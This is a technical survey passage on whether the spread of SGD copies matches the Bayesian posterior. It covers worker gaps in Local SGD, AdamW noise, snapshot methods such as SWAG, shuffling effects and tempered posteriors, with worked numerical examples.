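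In *Beyond Gaussian Calibration*, Li, Lei and Wu (November 2026) study workers that take one step at a constant learning rate, average with their neighbours in a network, and use their own current weights rather than an average over time. They simulated 1,728 workers on a three-dimensional grid with skewed gradient noise. The nominal 95% Gaussian interval missed on one side 4.3% of the time and on the other 0.6%, when each should have been 2.5%. Total coverage was about 95%, but a decision that depended on one side would have been badly calibrated. In large three-dimensional grids, a worker's own latest gradient can supply 29% of the variance of its weights, which keeps the sum of noise terms from becoming Gaussian. Resampling the few most influential noise terms from observed gradients brought the two error rates to 2.7% and 2.35%.

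### Assumptions that deep networks break

The theorems for averaged SGD assume one minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Deep networks have many minima and many directions in which the loss is almost flat, so A⁻¹ is enormous or undefined. Averaging workers that started from different random weights also fails, as in the earlier two-unit example. Zhu and colleagues got accurate coverage on two non-convex problems, one with 10 weights and the other locating a signal source from noisy distance measurements. But in the 10-weight problem, they estimated the average size of the weights in SGD's stationary distribution, not the position of a minimum.

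Many training runs hold the learning rate constant for long periods or cut it to nearly zero at the end, and neither matches the decay schedule i^(−α). Xie and Zhang's *A Statistical Online Inference Approach in Averaged Stochastic Approximation* extends random scaling to constant rates by treating the run as a Markov chain. The averaged weights then converge to the mean of the chain's stationary distribution, which generally differs from θ* unless the loss is quadratic.

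In the formula with n in the denominator, n is the number of examples that SGD has not seen before. Suppose a run makes ten passes through N examples. Its average approaches the minimum for that data set, and the remaining optimization noise has covariance of about A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(10N). The sampling error still has covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N, so an interval based on the noise within the run would be about three times too narrow. The spread across workers with separate shares of the data is safer to use, because each worker approaches the minimum for its own share and those minima differ by the sampling error. Copies trained on identical data, as in a deep ensemble, lack this protection.

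The limits hold for a fixed number of weights as the data grow. For linear and logistic regression, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the plug-in estimator's error that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of weights. For a regression with 500 weights and 100 examples, they had to assume that all but a few of the true weights were zero and use a different algorithm with a correction for bias. That algorithm's 95% intervals covered the true values 87% to 92% of the time. A typical deep network also has more weights than training examples, but we can't assume that nearly all of its weights should be zero.

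## The case that parallel workers reveal gradient noise and curvature

In Local SGD, the gaps between workers build up only in the few steps since the last synchronization. According to an analysis by Dimlioglu and colleagues, gradient noise pushes the workers apart during those steps while curvature partly pulls them back, and the workers end up furthest apart along the sharp directions of the loss.

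### How a gap grows during a round

Let θᵢ(t) be the weights of worker i after t steps of a round, θ̄(t) the average over the M workers, and dᵢ(t) = θᵢ(t) − θ̄(t) the worker's deviation. After the last step, dᵢ(τ) is the worker gap. Each step is

θᵢ(t) = θᵢ(t−1) − η[∇L(θᵢ(t−1)) + εᵢ(t)],

where εᵢ(t) is the gradient noise in that worker's batch. While the workers are close together, the gradient at one worker is nearly the gradient at their average plus a correction for curvature:

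∇L(θᵢ) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + A dᵢ.

The deviations sum to zero, so averaging over the workers leaves only ∇L(θ̄). Subtracting the average step from worker i's step therefore cancels this common gradient, however large it is, and leaves

dᵢ(t) = (I − ηA) dᵢ(t−1) − η[εᵢ(t) − ε̄(t)],

where ε̄(t) is the workers' average noise. This is an advantage over the theory of snapshots, which needs a run that has settled near a minimum. The recurrence for the gaps also holds while the loss is still falling.

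Since dᵢ(0) = 0, the gap is a sum of τ noise terms, and each later step multiplies the earlier terms by (I − ηA):

dᵢ(τ) ≈ −η Σₛ (I − ηA)^(τ−s) [εᵢ(s) − ε̄(s)].

The noise in one batch has covariance C/b, which Dimlioglu and colleagues write as Σ_c. Subtracting the average over M independent workers multiplies this by (1 − 1/M). If the noise is also independent from step to step, the covariances add:

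Cov(gap) ≈ (η²/b)(1 − 1/M) Σ_q (I − ηA)^q C (I − ηA)^q, for q from 0 to τ − 1.

The spread S divides by M − 1 instead of M, which on average removes the factor (1 − 1/M).

### One direction at a time

Suppose that C and A share their eigenvectors, and take a direction with curvature λ and noise variance c. The gap variance in that direction is

(η²/b)(1 − 1/M) c [1 + (1 − ηλ)² + … + (1 − ηλ)^(2(τ−1))].

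The bracket sums the noise from τ steps, with each step's noise shrunk by the steps that follow it. Later steps barely shrink the noise in a flat direction, so the bracket is close to τ there, and it is smaller in a sharp direction, where they shrink the noise more.

For example, with η = 0.1 and τ = 5, the bracket is 1.55 for a sharp direction with λ = 4 and 4.92 for a flat one with λ = 0.04. If the noise variance equals the curvature in both directions, as it does when the model is correct, the noise variance is 100 times as large in the sharp direction, but the gap variance is only about 32 times as large. The ratio of gap variances would be 100 after a single step, and over very long rounds it would fall to near 1, because settled SGD snapshots have nearly equal spread in the two directions.

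The argument of Dimlioglu and colleagues would fail if the noise were equally strong in all directions, because the gap variance in this example would then be only about a third as large in the sharp direction as in the flat one.

### How noise grows with curvature

The usual reason for expecting strong noise in sharp directions is that C = A for a correct model trained on a negative log-likelihood. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that deep learning models rarely meet this condition. Training labels are fixed, so a classifier would meet it only by giving every correct label a probability of exactly 1, which takes infinitely large weights.

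They propose a relation that doesn't need the condition. Each example has its own Hessian, and A is the average of these Hessians. Under their assumptions, C is proportional to the average of the squared Hessians. Squaring gives extra weight to directions in which some examples have very high curvature, so the noise should grow at least as fast as the curvature. If the noise variance is proportional to λ^γ, where λ is the curvature, and every example's loss curves upwards, γ must lie between 1 and 2.

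Zhang and colleagues fitted the exponent γ in small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using one layer of about 2,500 weights in each. With squared-error loss, γ was between 0.96 and 1.12, so the noise was roughly proportional to curvature. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, γ was between 1.08 and 1.51.

They also checked whether C and A share eigenvectors, as the one-direction formula requires. In a convolutional network, the average correlation between the noise in different Hessian directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after they rotated C at random, so the match is good but not exact. A more serious limitation is that the exponent differs between layers, falling towards the output, and no single power law fits all the layers together. The relation therefore ranks directions better within a layer than across layers.

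If c = λ^γ with γ ≥ 1, the gap variance increases with λ for every round length, as long as the learning rate is low enough for SGD to be stable (ηλ < 2).

The spread between workers is close to the opposite of the posterior's spread. Posterior variance along a direction is 1/(Nλ), so it falls as the curvature λ rises, while the gap variance after a few steps rises roughly as λ^γ. Workers therefore differ most in the combinations of weights that the data determine best. The size of the gap variance is also wrong, because it depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps but not on N. Ten times as much data would make the posterior variance ten times smaller but leave the gaps about as large.

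### Checking the gaps against the Hessian

Dimlioglu and colleagues tested the prediction on three networks small enough for them to compute the sharp directions directly:

- a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units, on MNIST
- a convolutional network with two blocks of 32 channels, on CIFAR-10
- a two-layer transformer, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative

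Each network trained on 5,000 examples divided among four workers, with batches of 50 and five local steps per round, for 10,000 steps. The optimizer was plain SGD without momentum or weight decay, and the loss was squared error, for which γ is about 1. Squared error makes this a demanding test because cross-entropy should concentrate the gaps more strongly in sharp directions.

Every 25 steps, the researchers computed the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian on all 5,000 examples. They treated the top 10 directions as sharp for the two image tasks and the top 2 for SST-2, one per class. They pooled gaps from several rounds in a buffer, adding three per round and discarding the oldest, so a buffer of 24 gaps covers eight rounds.

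They then asked how much of the gradient's sharp component the buffer captures. Let g be the full gradient, P the projection onto the sharp directions and Q the projection onto all combinations of the buffered gaps. The measure is

ρ = 1 − ‖P(I − Q)g‖ / ‖Pg‖.

Suppose the only sharp direction is (1, 0), the buffer holds only the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient is (1, 0). Removing the buffer's direction from the gradient leaves (0.36, −0.48). The sharp part has shrunk from 1 to 0.36, so ρ is 0.64. Chance would contribute little to ρ in the MNIST network, which has about 199,000 weights, because 48 random directions would capture only about 0.02% of the sharp component.

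The gaps captured a large share of the sharp component in all three networks. For SST-2, even small buffers removed most of it. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, ρ rose steadily as the buffer grew from 12 gaps to 48.

The measure has two weaknesses as a test of the theory. It weights each sharp direction by how much of the gradient lies along it, so a buffer could miss a sharp direction with little gradient along it and still score well. It also treats all directions in the buffer alike, however much the workers differed along each one. The experiments support the claim that gaps contain the sharp directions, but they do not test whether the gap variances have the sizes that the formula predicts.

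### Why short rounds work better

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, capture was highest with rounds of two steps, lower with five and lowest with ten. A buffer of 24 gaps at τ = 2 did about as well as one of 48 gaps at τ = 5. On SST-2, round length mattered little, probably because there were only two directions to find.

Dimlioglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the assumption that the Hessian stays fixed during a round. The longer the workers travel, the more the curvature changes, and the less their gaps reflect the curvature at the point where they meet. Another possible reason, based on the covariance formula, is that each extra step lets curvature shrink the gaps further in sharp directions. The age of the gaps may also matter, since the buffer of 24 gaps at τ = 2 reaches back 16 steps, while the buffer of 48 at τ = 5 reaches back 80.

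### Damping the gap directions

If the gaps do point along sharp directions, they should be useful for steering the optimizer. Sharp directions limit the learning rate, because too long a step along them overshoots. Dimlioglu and colleagues first confirmed that little useful progress happens along sharp directions. Training stalled or diverged when they kept only the sharp part of the workers' average update, using the true Hessian directions, but went about as well as ordinary Local SGD when they kept only the rest.

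They then replaced the Hessian directions with the buffered gaps. At each synchronization, they split the average update into the parts inside and outside the span of the buffer and multiplied each part by a factor between 0 and 2. They had already tuned the learning rate of ordinary Local SGD for each network, so the baseline was fair.

Damping the part inside the buffer tended to speed up training and often led to a lower final loss, most visibly in the transformer, while amplifying it slowed training. Damping the part outside the buffer slowed training severely, and amplifying it helped, though the largest factors made the loss unstable. This is independent evidence that the gaps reveal directions in which the optimizer already moves too far. The comparison covers only training loss, so it does not show that the filtered networks predict better on new data.

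Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, obtained a related gain in language models with 178 million or more weights, without using the gaps between workers. They decompose the workers' average update for each weight matrix into its singular directions and give them all the same strength, which damps the strongest ones. This beat ordinary DiLoCo by a margin that grew as they added workers. However, the strongest directions of an update need not be the sharp directions of the loss, so the result is only analogous.

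### Limits of the theory

Even the largest of these networks are tiny by current standards, and the theory assumes plain SGD and a Hessian that stays constant during each round. A constant Hessian is plausible over five steps, but language-model runs commonly take 30 to 100 steps per round.

The assumption of fresh noise at every step is also only approximate. Each worker drew its batches from its own 1,250 examples, and the average gradient over those differs slightly from the average over all 5,000, a difference that repeats at every step. It adds roughly τbM/N times the variance that batch noise contributes, or about a fifth in these experiments. The difference's covariance is also proportional to C, so it changes the size of the gaps more than their shape.

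### A derivation for AdamW

Large runs use AdamW for the inner steps, so the SGD formula does not apply. The following derivation gives a rough replacement. It assumes that noise dominates the gradient and ignores the pull of curvature within a round.

AdamW moves weight k by −ηmₖ/√vₖ, where mₖ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and vₖ a running average of their squares. A batch gradient with mean gₖ and variance Cₖₖ/b has a mean square of gₖ² + Cₖₖ/b, so when noise dominates, vₖ ≈ Cₖₖ/b. Each gradient eventually moves the weight by about η/√vₖ times its own value. The noise in one step therefore contributes a variance of

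η² (Cₖₖ/b) / vₖ ≈ η².

After τ steps, the variance across independent workers is about η²τ for every weight, regardless of the noise level, batch size or curvature. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 30 steps, the standard deviation is about 0.0016. The running average in mₖ lowers the variance because the last few gradients have not yet had their full effect. At the usual decay of 0.9, the factor of 30 becomes about 21 for every weight.

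If two weights have gradient noise with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the gap variance after short rounds of SGD is 10,000 times as large for the first weight as for the second. With AdamW, the two variances are about equal, so the diagonal of S carries almost no information about which weights the data determine. That information is in vₖ, which every worker already stores.

The variance can differ between directions even when every single weight has the same variance. In matrix form the spread is about η²τR, where R is the correlation matrix of the gradient noise. If the noise in two weights has a correlation of 0.9, the variance along (1, 1) is 19 times that along (1, −1). *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for a single idealized step, where dividing by each weight's exact standard deviation leaves all the correlations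 in place.

### Measurements in language models

Belilovsky and colleagues also measured the covariance in a language model with 178 million weights trained on 64 workers. They took the synchronized weights after 75 rounds, restored each worker's saved optimizer state, and reran the local steps 32 times per worker on different data. They did this for four inner optimizers, including Muon, SOAP and SPlus. Muon gives the singular directions of each matrix update equal strength. SOAP rotates the gradients into coordinates where they are less correlated, then applies Adam's division. SPlus uses the same kind of rotation but keeps only the signs.

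The table gives the anisotropy of the noise in the workers' updates, which is 0 when the variance is the same in every direction. It also gives the curvature along the noisiest direction after one step, as a multiple of the average curvature along random directions.

| Inner optimizer | Anisotropy, 1 step | Anisotropy, 30 steps | Curvature ratio, 8 workers | Curvature ratio, 64 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
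| AdamW | 35 | 11 | 86–170 | 460–730 |
| Muon | 3.8 | 3.3 | 6.4–7.7 | 47–100 |
| SOAP | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1–3.2 | 4.2–5.2 |
| SPlus | 0.43 | 2.4 | 1.5–1.6 | 1.5 |

The AdamW row extends the main finding of Dimlioglu and colleagues to a much larger model and a different optimizer. AdamW workers still disagree most along a very sharp direction, so the correlations that remain after the division matter a great deal. Noise spread evenly over about 9,300 of the 11.4 million measured directions, and zero in the others, would give an anisotropy of 35. The anisotropy falls to 11 after 30 steps, as expected if curvature pulls the workers back together in sharp directions, though other effects could also cause the fall.

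The other rows are a problem for treating worker gaps as posterior samples. The architecture and data are the same in every row, but the shape of the noise changes enormously with the optimizer, and a posterior does not depend on the optimizer. Part of the difference may come from the weights, since each optimizer had trained its own model before the measurement. The measurements also cover only one moment in training and six weight matrices, and they include curvature only for the noisiest direction.

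The best evidence on the size of the spread comes from *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models of 125 million to 6.8 billion weights with Adam. The standard deviation of the weights across copies rose during the warm-up, peaked when the learning rate was highest and shrank as the rate decayed. Its correlation with the learning rate was between 0.91 and 0.97. The standard deviation is also proportional to η in the derivation above, but the match is loose because NoLoCo averages the copies only in random pairs, so they never become identical. The spread therefore behaves differently from a posterior, which would not narrow just because the learning rate was lowered.

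Two other groups recorded how well the workers' updates agree. Douillard and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between them began at about 0.1, stayed near 0 for most of training and ended at about −0.1. At a similarity of 0.1, only about a tenth of the squared length of a worker's update is movement shared with the others. Independent noise alone would not make the similarity negative, so something else, perhaps the separate optimizer states, must have pushed the workers in opposite directions at the end. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces each round to two numbers, the average squared distance that the workers move and the share of it that remains after averaging. It uses them to set the length of the next round, and needed 27% fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo. Neither number depends on the directions in which the workers disagree.

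## Is the spread widest where the data say least?

Near a minimum, the posterior variance along a direction is 1/(Nλ), where λ is the curvature of the mean loss. The spread of copies should therefore be widest along the flattest directions. After short rounds, the gaps between workers tend to be widest along the steepest directions instead. The spreads of snapshots and averages fall somewhere in between.

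### One sharp direction and one flat direction

Take N = 50,000 training examples, batches of b = 50 and a learning rate of η = 0.01, so that one epoch has 1,000 steps. The curvature is 10 along one direction and 0.01 along the other. The prior is weak and the model is correct, so C = A. Leaving out the factor 1 − 1/M for worker gaps, the variances are:

| Source of the copies | Sharp direction | Flat direction |
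|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Workers after 5 local steps | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Long-run SGD | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-run SGD at the best single rate, 0.0004 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Averages over one epoch | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-run SGD with the ideal preconditioner | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻³ |

Most of the table follows from the relaxation time, 1/(ηλ), which is roughly the number of steps for which the noise from one batch still affects the weights. At η = 0.01, the relaxation time is 10 steps in the sharp direction and 10,000 steps, or ten epochs, in the flat one. The noise in each step adds variance η²λ/b, which is 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the sharp direction and 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the flat one.

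Five local steps are much shorter than the relaxation time in the flat direction, so the noise there adds up to five times its one-step variance. In the sharp direction, curvature has already removed about a third of the accumulated variance. Workers therefore differ almost 700 times as much in the sharp direction as in the flat one, although the posterior is 1,000 times narrower in the sharp direction.

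Over a long run, the variance settles at the one-step variance times half the relaxation time. This product is the same in both directions because C = A. Lowering the learning rate to the best single rate derived by Mandt and colleagues shrinks both variances equally, leaving them at twice the posterior variance in the sharp direction and 1/500 of it in the flat one. The variances also take a long time to reach these values, because the relaxation time in the flat direction rises to 250 epochs.

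One epoch is 100 relaxation times in the sharp direction, so averaging the snapshots over an epoch gives something very close to a posterior sample. It is only a tenth of a relaxation time in the flat direction, where the weights barely move and their average varies about as much as a single snapshot. Longer windows would give the spread the right shape, but only if each covered many times the flat direction's ten-epoch relaxation time. The averages would then vary too little and need rescaling by the number of epochs in a window.

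The ideal preconditioner gives each direction its own learning rate, here 0.0002 and 0.2, which makes the relaxation time 500 steps in both. The required rate grows without limit as the gradient noise vanishes, and a direction with a curvature of 10⁻⁵ would need a rate of 200. Mandt and colleagues suggest capping the rate and adding artificial noise wherever the gradient noise is too weak. With a cap of 0.01, the flat direction in this example would need 19 times as much artificial noise as batch noise, so nearly all its spread would come from the artificial noise.

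The same example applies to independently started networks, but it has only one minimum, so it leaves out their main advantage, which is that they can reach different minima. Suppose the starting weights have variance 1 and the learning rate falls to zero at the end, which removes the batch noise. The variance left in the flat direction is then the part of the starting variance that training has not yet erased, which is 0.14 after 10 epochs, 0.0025 after 30 and 2 × 10⁻⁹ after 100. The value after 30 epochs is close to the posterior variance only because of when training stopped.

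### Inverting the spread

After a short round, the spread of the workers is approximately (η²τ/b) C, so it estimates the gradient noise covariance. If C = A, it is also an estimate of the curvature, and the posterior covariance comes from its inverse:

(NA)⁻¹ ≈ (η²τ/(bN)) S⁻¹.

The factor in front is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the example. Dividing it by the workers' variance gives 2 × 10⁻³ for the flat direction, which is correct, and 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the sharp one, which is 46% too high because curvature had begun to pull the workers together. One can correct for the pull by solving

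gap variance = (η/b) (1 − (1 − ηλ)^(2τ)) / (2 − ηλ)

for λ. The correction works only for short rounds, because the right-hand side levels off. After 100 local steps, a direction with curvature 10 has only about a fifth more variance than one with curvature 1, and a small error in the measured variance then becomes a large error in λ.

So a spread that is wrong as it stands may still contain the right information, at least in two dimensions with exact variances. But real gaps make the inversion fragile for several reasons.

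The most obvious problem is rank. Dimlioglu and colleagues can collect only M − 1 independent gaps per round, so S has no inverse in any sizeable network. The usual remedy is damping, which means adding a small number δ to the diagonal of S before inverting. Setting δ = η²τ/(bNγ²) is equivalent to a Gaussian prior of variance γ². In the example, a prior variance of 1 gives δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But then every direction perpendicular to the stored gaps gets the full prior variance of 1, as if the data contained no information about it. That is 500 times too large for a flat direction like the one above, and 500,000 times too large for a sharp direction that the gaps missed. Heavier damping distorts the estimate in directions that the gaps did cover. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the estimate for the flat direction is 11 times too small. In a model with billions of weights, the choice of δ determines the estimate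 in almost every direction.

Inverting the sample variance also increases sampling error. With M independent Gaussian copies, the inverse is on average (M − 1)/(M − 3) times its true value, or 1.4 times for eight copies and 3 times for four. For three copies the average is infinite. The bias grows with the number of directions, so inverting a 100-dimensional covariance from 128 copies overstates the posterior variance almost fivefold on average.

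The last difficulty is the assumption that C = A. Zhang, Yang and Tu found that in some layers, noise grew as fast as curvature to the power 1.5. With that exponent, inverting S would make the flat direction look about 32,000 times as wide as the sharp one, when the true ratio is 1,000. The two matrices can also differ in overall size, as in the earlier regression, where the real noise variance was 9 and the model assumed 1. There C = 9A, so the inverted spread would be nine times too small.

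A and C may also have different eigenvectors. If those of C are rotated by 10 degrees from those of A, inversion mixes some of the very large flat-direction variance into the sharp direction, making the estimated variance there about 30 times too large. If the workers run AdamW, the diagonal of S is nearly constant, so inverting the diagonal gives nearly the same variance for every weight.

### Measurements in trained networks

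The example assumes a quadratic loss and a well-behaved minimum. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) measured the variance along a real training run, using a network with two hidden layers of 50 units trained on MNIST. They tracked the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten epochs late in training, when the loss was changing slowly, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the weights had moved most. Apart from the first direction, 35 of them held more than 90% of the variance.

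The flatness F in each direction was measured as the width of the region around the solution in which the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its value there. The variance along a direction fell roughly as F⁻⁴ for several batch sizes and learning rates. At a given loss, curvature scales as F⁻², so the variance grew as about the square of the curvature. Posterior variance would instead be inversely proportional to the curvature.

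Feng and Tu found this surprising because a particle in a physical system at a fixed temperature moves furthest in the directions where the energy rises least, just as the posterior is widest where the loss is flattest. They attribute this to the noise in SGD, which, unlike a fixed temperature, weakens in flat directions. They also point out that the relaxation time is long when the loss is small. Over a much shorter window, the weights wander at random and the variance depends on the strength of the noise, as it does for workers in a short round. However, their theory predicts a variance proportional to F⁻², while they measured a steeper F⁻⁴. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) tries to derive the relation from first principles in networks without nonlinear units, where the weights of each layer can be followed analytically.

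Part of the steepness may come from the method. Principal component analysis selects the directions that varied most over a finite stretch of the run, so the same variance is used both to choose the directions and to compare them. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, attribute significant artefacts in the earlier result to this and measure along the eigenvectors of the Hessian instead. They also found that an ordinary detail of training changes the theory.

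### What shuffling does

Most training code shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch, whereas in the theory of Mandt and colleagues every batch is a random draw from the whole data set. With shuffling and fixed weights, the batch gradients of one epoch average to the full gradient, so their noise sums to zero. The noise in any two batches from the same epoch therefore has a small negative correlation of −1/(N/b − 1), or about −0.001 in the example.

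Such a small correlation matters little in the sharp direction, where the effect of a batch lasts only 10 steps. In the flat direction, the effect of a batch lasts far longer than an epoch, so the noise of a whole epoch nearly cancels and the weights return almost to where they started. After k steps of an epoch of K = N/b steps, their variance around the starting point is about (η²c/b) k(1 − k/K), where c is the noise variance of one example. Averaged over the epoch, this is (η²c/b) K/6.

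In the example, that gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the flat direction, where the theory without shuffling predicts 10⁻⁴ and the posterior variance is 2 × 10⁻³. Kühn and Rosenow locate the boundary between the two regimes at a curvature of

3(1 − β) b/(ηN),

where β is the momentum, 0 in this case. The boundary is then 0.3. Above it the variance is the same in every direction if C is proportional to A. Below it the variance is proportional to the curvature, so the flattest directions have the least.

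The same reasoning applies to methods based on snapshots, if the noise does not change as the weights move. SWAG normally takes its snapshot at the end of an epoch, when the weights have returned close to where they started. Solving the same model for those moments alone gives a flat variance of about 8 × 10⁻⁸, some 40 times less than the average over all steps. In the formula for averaged SGD, the variance of an epoch average comes from the sum of the noise terms, which shuffling sets to zero. In the sharp direction, only the small difference between the first and last weights remains, and the variance of the average drops from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Getting one posterior sample per pass through the data therefore depends on drawing examples at random with replacement, or at least on averaging over windows that do not coincide with epochs.

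Kühn and Rosenow tested their theory on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 with a momentum of 0.9 and 1,000 batches per epoch. They trained it for 100 epochs with a falling learning rate, then held the rate at 0.0007 for 20 more and recorded the weights at every step. They could not store a covariance for all the weights, so they projected the recorded weights onto the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The measured correlation of the noise closely matched the prediction. The weight variance grew as curvature to the power 1.08 below the boundary, where the predicted power was 1, and was roughly constant above it. A residual network gave similar results.

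They subtracted the weights' steady drift before computing any variance, because it was still large compared with the noise after the loss had levelled off. They warn that over periods longer than 20 epochs the drift changes direction and could make the variances in flat directions larger than predicted.

Drift may also explain why the results for SWAG conflict with Feng and Tu's. Maddox and colleagues found that the loss rose more slowly along directions in which SWAG's variance was larger, as in a posterior, while Feng and Tu found the reverse. SWAG collected its snapshots over 140 epochs at a high learning rate, without subtracting drift. Steady movement along a flat valley would produce a large variance in a flat direction, whereas noise alone would produce variance mostly in sharp directions. If drift is the explanation, both groups measured correctly, and SWAG's large variances come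 partly from weights that were still drifting. Nobody seems to have separated drift from noise in the same run.

### Testing the assumptions behind the snapshot theory

Maddox and colleagues anticipated the objection that their variances might be inverted, because SGD oscillates most in sharp directions. They agree that their two-weight example gives the right shape only because the noise is equal in all directions. They then checked whether the theory of Mandt and colleagues applies to trained networks.

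The assumption that gradient noise stays constant held up fairly well. Late in training, at a constant learning rate, the total gradient variance tr C was nearly constant for a VGG-16 and a PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. The assumption that the loss curves upward in every direction failed, since the Hessian of the trained PreResNet-164 had a smallest eigenvalue of −272, against a largest of 3,580. The assumption that gradient noise reaches every direction probably failed too.

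The formula for the best learning rate gave values between 1 and 4, when a usable rate was 0.1 or lower. This can happen because the formula, 2bD/(N tr C), grows with the number of weights D. Adding 98 directions with almost no curvature or noise to the two-direction example raises D from 2 to 100 but barely changes tr C, so the best rate rises fiftyfold to 0.02. The variance in the sharp direction is then 100 times the posterior's. The formula makes the ratio of these variances average 1 across all directions, so when 98 of the ratios are close to 0, the rest must average far above 1. Maddox and colleagues suggest replacing D with an effective number of weights or with the rank of the noise.

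Maddox and colleagues concede that SWAG probably underestimates the variance along random directions. This is more serious than it may appear, because SWAG relies almost entirely on its diagonal term there. The diagonal version had almost no variance along the main eigenvectors of the full SWAG covariance, so it did not reproduce the variance even in the directions that SWAG measured best.

### Temperature and scale

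Even if the spread of the copies has the wrong size, it might have the right shape. The copies would then be draws from a tempered posterior, whose temperature T differs from the true posterior's 1/N. Near a minimum, tempering multiplies the covariance by a single number, which a user could fit on validation data.

In the example, the variance along a direction is T/λ, so the implied temperature is the variance times the curvature. For the posterior this is 2 × 10⁻⁵ in both directions. For long-run SGD it is 10⁻³ in the sharp direction, which is 50 times too high, and 10⁻⁶ in the flat one, which is 20 times too low. No single scaling factor fixes both, because correcting the sharp variance leaves the flat variance 1,000 times too small, and correcting the flat variance makes the sharp one 1,000 times too large. Maddox and colleagues tried multiplying the SWAG covariance by different constants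 and got the best predictions at 0.25 and 0.5, which is mostly a correction for counting each weight's variance twice. Choosing a scale by predictive score cannot reveal this kind of error in the relative variances of different directions.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) defends a version of the tempered posterior without assuming that the loss is a bowl. It uses singular learning theory, which describes minima where the loss stays flat along whole curves or surfaces. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. If the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in all D directions, the volume shrinks as ε^(D/2) and the coefficient is D/2. A weight θ that enters the loss as θ⁴ contributes ¼, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes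 nothing. Hennick and De Baerdemacker estimated a coefficient of 39 for TinyStories-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights. By this estimate, almost every direction is degenerate and the Gaussian with covariance (NA)⁻¹ describes the posterior poorly.

One study models late training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends slow movement. In ordinary diffusion, the distance travelled grows as the square root of time. In the study's runs, it grew as the 0.33rd power for the smallest language model and only the 0.004th power for a ResNet-18, so training that network for longer would barely have widened the spread of its snapshots. If one number describes the strength of the diffusion, the process settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−L/T) within each region, where L is the loss and the temperature T depends on the local geometry. Raising this distribution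 to a suitable power and multiplying by the prior recovers the posterior.

To test this, they trained many identical small networks on a toy two-dimensional data set, used SGLD samples to approximate the posterior and grouped the solutions into clusters. Plain SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they tempered the posterior, the two distributions over clusters nearly coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009. They chose the length scale that sets the temperature by how well the resulting distribution fitted the SGD runs, so the agreement was not a prediction. The comparison also covers only how often training ends in each cluster and doesn't test how wide the spread is along each direction within a cluster.

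The disagreement is about the width of the spread, which depends mostly on using a single diffusion strength. This assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, the condition under which SGD's spread has the right shape. Hennick and De Baerdemacker argue that this becomes a reasonable approximation late in training with large batches. Kühn and Rosenow, using batches of 50, measured noise that varies strongly with curvature.

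### Do the flat directions matter?

Supporters of snapshot methods can accept most of this but reply that only the posterior over predictions matters, not the posterior over weights. Maddox and colleagues cite evidence that SGD moves mainly within the directions of largest curvature, where predictions change fastest. Supporters could argue that a spread confined to those directions would still capture the variation that matters for predictions.

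We can quantify this reply by treating the two-direction example as a linear regression with unit noise, where a direction's curvature λ is the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to the weight. On training inputs, each direction then adds λ times its variance to the variance of the prediction. Under the posterior, every direction adds the same amount, 1/N or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Under long-run SGD, the sharp direction adds 10⁻³ and the flat one adds 10⁻⁶. Missing one flat direction therefore barely changes the predictive variance on familiar inputs, which supports the reply. But there are many flat directions, and under the posterior 50,000 of them would together add a variance of 1, as much as the noise in the outcome.

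Kühn and Rosenow removed from LeNet's trained weights the part that lay along the sharpest Hessian eigenvectors and measured the test accuracy. Accuracy was 63% for the whole network, 54% without the top 35 directions and 44% without the top 5,000. It fell to 10%, the level of guessing, only after they had removed about 7,000. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment moves the weights by a large amount instead of varying them within the posterior. Still, it suggests that thousands of directions matter for predictions even in a tiny network, far more than the 20 deviations that SWAG stores.

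The reply is weaker for unfamiliar inputs. In the example, the flat direction is flat only because the output barely depends on it for the training inputs, where the output's gradient along it has a typical size of 0.1. Suppose a new kind of input has a gradient of 10 along that direction. The posterior standard deviation of the prediction from that direction is then 0.45, a clear warning. Snapshots from long-run SGD give 0.1, shuffled SGD gives 0.02, and workers after five steps give 0.003.

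Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) study the extreme case in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the weights attached to them multiply zero in every training example. The data contain no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior. In copies from training, weight decay pulls these weights to zero, as it did the unused weight in the earlier linear example, so snapshots and workers agree almost perfectly on them. The same holds for any combination of input pixels that is constant across the training set.

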